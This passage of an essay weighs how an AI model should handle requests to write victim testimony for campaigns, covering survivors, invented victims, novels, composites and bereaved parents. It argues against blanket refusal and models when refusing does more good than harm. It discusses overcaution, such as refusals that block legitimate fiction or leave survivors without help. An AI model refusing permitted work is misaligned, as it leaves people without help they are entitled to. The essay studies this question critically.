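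The best objection to helping a victim write her testimony is that the help can damage it. A model may remove the odd details that make an account believable, or add a plausible one that never happened. If she discloses the help, she may also lose support, as the AI-edited fundraising letters did. These are reasons to edit lightly and keep to her facts. She can weigh the possible loss of support herself, and she may prefer it to not being understood.

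Relatives and advocates also have a claim to be heard, because they can describe the victim's life and their own loss. That claim does not make their opinions the victim's, but a model can help them speak in their own names. Even a strict rule against reconstructed testimony would allow most of this help.

Fiction also needs invented suffering. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) helped turn American readers against slavery through fictional characters, and Stowe then published a second book documenting the real cases behind it. A model that refused to write such fiction would inconvenience many writers and stop few frauds, because anyone can already copy a monologue from a library book, attach a photograph and call it testimony.

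Two practical arguments remain. A model cannot verify consent, and determined users can switch to an open model, which they can run on their own machines without the developer's rules. Both affect how much good a refusal does, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose a share q of the people making some request intend to deceive, and a refusal actually stops a share s of those people. Let H be the harm of one deception and C the cost of turning away one honest person. Refusing does more good than harm when

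q × s × H > (1 − q) × C, which is the same as q > C / (C + s × H)

If one deception does as much harm as turning away 50 honest people, and refusal stops half the deceivers, refusing makes sense once more than about 4 percent of those asking are deceivers. If nine out of ten deceivers switch to an open model instead, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured what share of deceivers refusal stops, and people will disagree about how much harm a deception does compared with turning away an honest person.

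By this calculation, a blanket policy is a mistake because the share of deceivers varies with the request. It is probably tiny among people who paste in their own account and ask for a shorter version, but it is much higher among people who want a quotation from a stranger. If the model offers some other help when it declines, turning away an honest person does less harm, so a smaller share of deceivers is enough to justify declining.

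A 2024 case shows that campaigns look for substitutes when a company cuts off access to its model. OpenAI removed a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, for a political committee that supported him. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* quotes the company's reasons, including "impersonating an individual without consent." The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that the committee would try again with an open-source model.

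But many people who misuse AI are not that determined. Marchal and colleagues found that most reported misuse relied on easily available features and needed little technical skill, so a refusal by the most convenient tool probably stops some of it. A company may also decline to take part in a deception even if it would happen anyway. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether that matters when the outcome is the same, and measuring s will not resolve the disagreement.

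### What a model can do short of refusing

A model can first ask where the words come from and whether the victim agreed to their use. A liar will say yes, so the answer doesn't prove consent. Asking is more useful with a careless staffer who hasn't thought about it. A false answer also leaves a record. Rijo reports that Anthropic has changed its policy to act when it suspects a violation, rather than when it learns of one, which makes that record more important.

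Another option is for the model to draft only from a statement the user supplies. It may cut, reorder or translate the statement, but it marks any missing fact with a placeholder such as "[what did the officer tell you?]". A user can still paste in a fake statement, but the user has to invent the substance, and the model only improves the prose.

Switching to the third person changes "I heard him on the stairs" to "She told police that she heard him on the stairs." The campaign then has to say how it knows what happened. The story may lose little persuasive power, since canvassers changed people's views by retelling an immigrant's story. But a third-person account can also be false, so the switch only helps when the events happened.

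A label in the script itself is harder to drop by accident than a note in the chat. But the user can delete it, and the experiments on deepfake warnings found that many people still rely on a video they know is fake. Adding a label is therefore a poor justification for writing an invented accusation against a named opponent.

Developers can build similar compromises into image tools. Since October 2026, OpenAI has responded to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations instead of realistic images, so that nobody mistakes them for evidence. OpenAI does not describe doing this for pictures of victims, but a drawn figure would suit a labelled dramatisation.

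The table compares the responses for six requests.

| Request | Refuse | Ask about consent and sources | Draft only from a supplied statement | Use the third person | Add a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A survivor's own speech | Leaves her without help | Ask only for missing facts | Best response | Takes away her voice | Her choice |
| A quotation from a victim in the news | Right for invented words | Ask for her real words | Good, if the statement is hers | Good, from published facts | Does not make the words hers |
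| An invented victim passed off as real | Right response | There is nobody to ask | There is no true statement | Still false | Helps only if the campaign will publish it |
| A novel | Blocks legitimate work | Only if it portrays real people | Unnecessary | The writer's choice | The cover is enough |
| A parent writing as a dead child | Defensible but harsh | Ask where it will appear | Good for the child's real words | Good, as a speech about the child | Essential, at the start |
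| A labelled composite | Too strict | Ask about the source cases | Good, if the sources agreed | Works well | Essential |

### Four requests with widely shared answers

A model should help a survivor write her own speech. OpenAI expressly allows this, and nothing in Anthropic's rules forbids it. If she asks for a stronger speech, the model can suggest a better order or a shorter opening, but it should not invent a threat that the attacker never made. One false detail could give her opponents a reason to dismiss everything else, and it could do more harm in an asylum claim or a trial. The model also cannot verify that the user is a survivor, and using only the details the user supplies limits how much it would contribute to a fraud.

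Whether a survivor should disclose AI help with her testimony is less settled. Politicians rarely disclose their speechwriters, and a rule requiring only survivors to disclose help would be hard to defend.

Suppose a staffer pastes in an article about a stabbing and asks for two moving sentences from the victim's sister. A model should not write them as a quotation, even if the staffer means well, because they would attribute to a real person words she never said. It can quote what the sister told the reporter, summarise the case and cite the article, or draft an email asking her for a comment. It could also leave a blank in the press release for her reply.

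Drafting a quotation for the sister to approve is a more borderline case. This is ordinary practice in public relations, and she might welcome it. The draft should be marked as unapproved, and it would be better for the model to offer the email first, since she may want nothing to do with the campaign. Leibowicz and Cardona note that the human rights group WITNESS thinks private citizens deserve more control over their likeness than people in power, which is a good reason to be stricter here than with satire of a senator.

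A model should decline to write testimony for an invented victim who will be presented as real. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid it, and even Farid's defence of The Shotline rested on its makers not trying to deceive anyone. The usual excuse is that the invented victim represents real ones. If those real victims exist, the campaign can look for one who is willing to speak, or label the account as a dramatisation, and the model can offer to help with either.

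Few users will say they plan to deceive. A more likely request is "Write a 30-second testimonial from a mother whose son was killed by a repeat offender." The campaign might have a real mother, an actress and a caption saying she is one, or neither. Asking "Who is she, and what has she told you?" distinguishes these cases better than refusing or complying, and an honest user can answer in a sentence.

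The main exception is research, such as an experiment comparing real and synthetic testimony, which would need an invented victim. Teachers may also want examples for a class on spotting fakes. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, which suits a laboratory with ethics approval better than leaving a model to guess the user's intentions.

A model should write victim testimony for a novel, including first-person accounts of rape, war or murder, where the story needs them and the company's other content rules allow. Readers of a novel know that the narrator is invented. Respeecher's point about immersion applies here, because a notice above every chapter would spoil the book without telling readers anything new. The answer would change if the user later asked to turn the chapter into a post by a local resident. It is also less clear if the novel portrays a real, living victim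 under her own name, because readers may believe the invented parts.

### Two requests that depend on contested values

Many people would find it cruel for a model to lecture a bereaved father on authorship when he asks for help writing as his dead child. Others think it is wrong to campaign in a dead child's voice at all. How a model should respond depends on whether the dead still have interests and how far parents may speak for their dead children. People sincerely disagree about both.

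Much also depends on the audience. If the father wants a letter to read aloud at the graveside, everyone there will know who wrote it, and a model has little reason to hesitate. If he wants to send the letter to 100 senators, he is using the child's authority to persuade strangers. A model could first offer to write it in the father's own voice, with any real sentences from the child's messages or homework. If he still prefers the child's voice, the letter could open with "My father wrote this. He believes it is what I would have told you." This is a compromise, because readers may still respond as if the child had written it, as Judge Lang's response to the Pelkey video suggests.

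Someone who puts honesty first might have the model write only the father's own speech, while someone who puts family authority first might drop the opening lines. Either way, the answer must not depend on the cause. Anthropic already tests whether its models treat opposing political views with equal depth, and a father who wants armed teachers should get the same help as one who wants fewer guns.

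A charity might ask a model for a monologue by a fictional girl in a forced marriage, drawn from five real cases, with a caption saying so. Most objections to invented testimony no longer apply, because the audience knows she isn't real. But a labelled composite can still mislead. If one girl in the files was beaten, another was sold at 13 and a third was turned away by the police, a script that gives all three experiences to one character describes a life that none of them had and that may be very rare. The model can reduce the problem by following one case closely, or by stating in the caption that the events happened to different people.

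The model should also ask whether the real girls agreed to the use of their stories, since relatives might recognise a distinctive detail. It is harder to say whether a charity can use a case without asking if it removes every such detail. WITNESS argued that creators should seek consent when they use a real person's likeness, but that consent should not be mandatory in every circumstance. A heavily disguised story is less closely tied to the person than a likeness is.

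People who expect political messages to meet the standards of journalism will reject composites, because newspapers do not print them as interviews. People who see campaign films as closer to drama will accept composites if they are clearly captioned. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging would still apply if the charity wanted the monologue for a mass campaign on a ballot measure, however carefully the caption described the girl.
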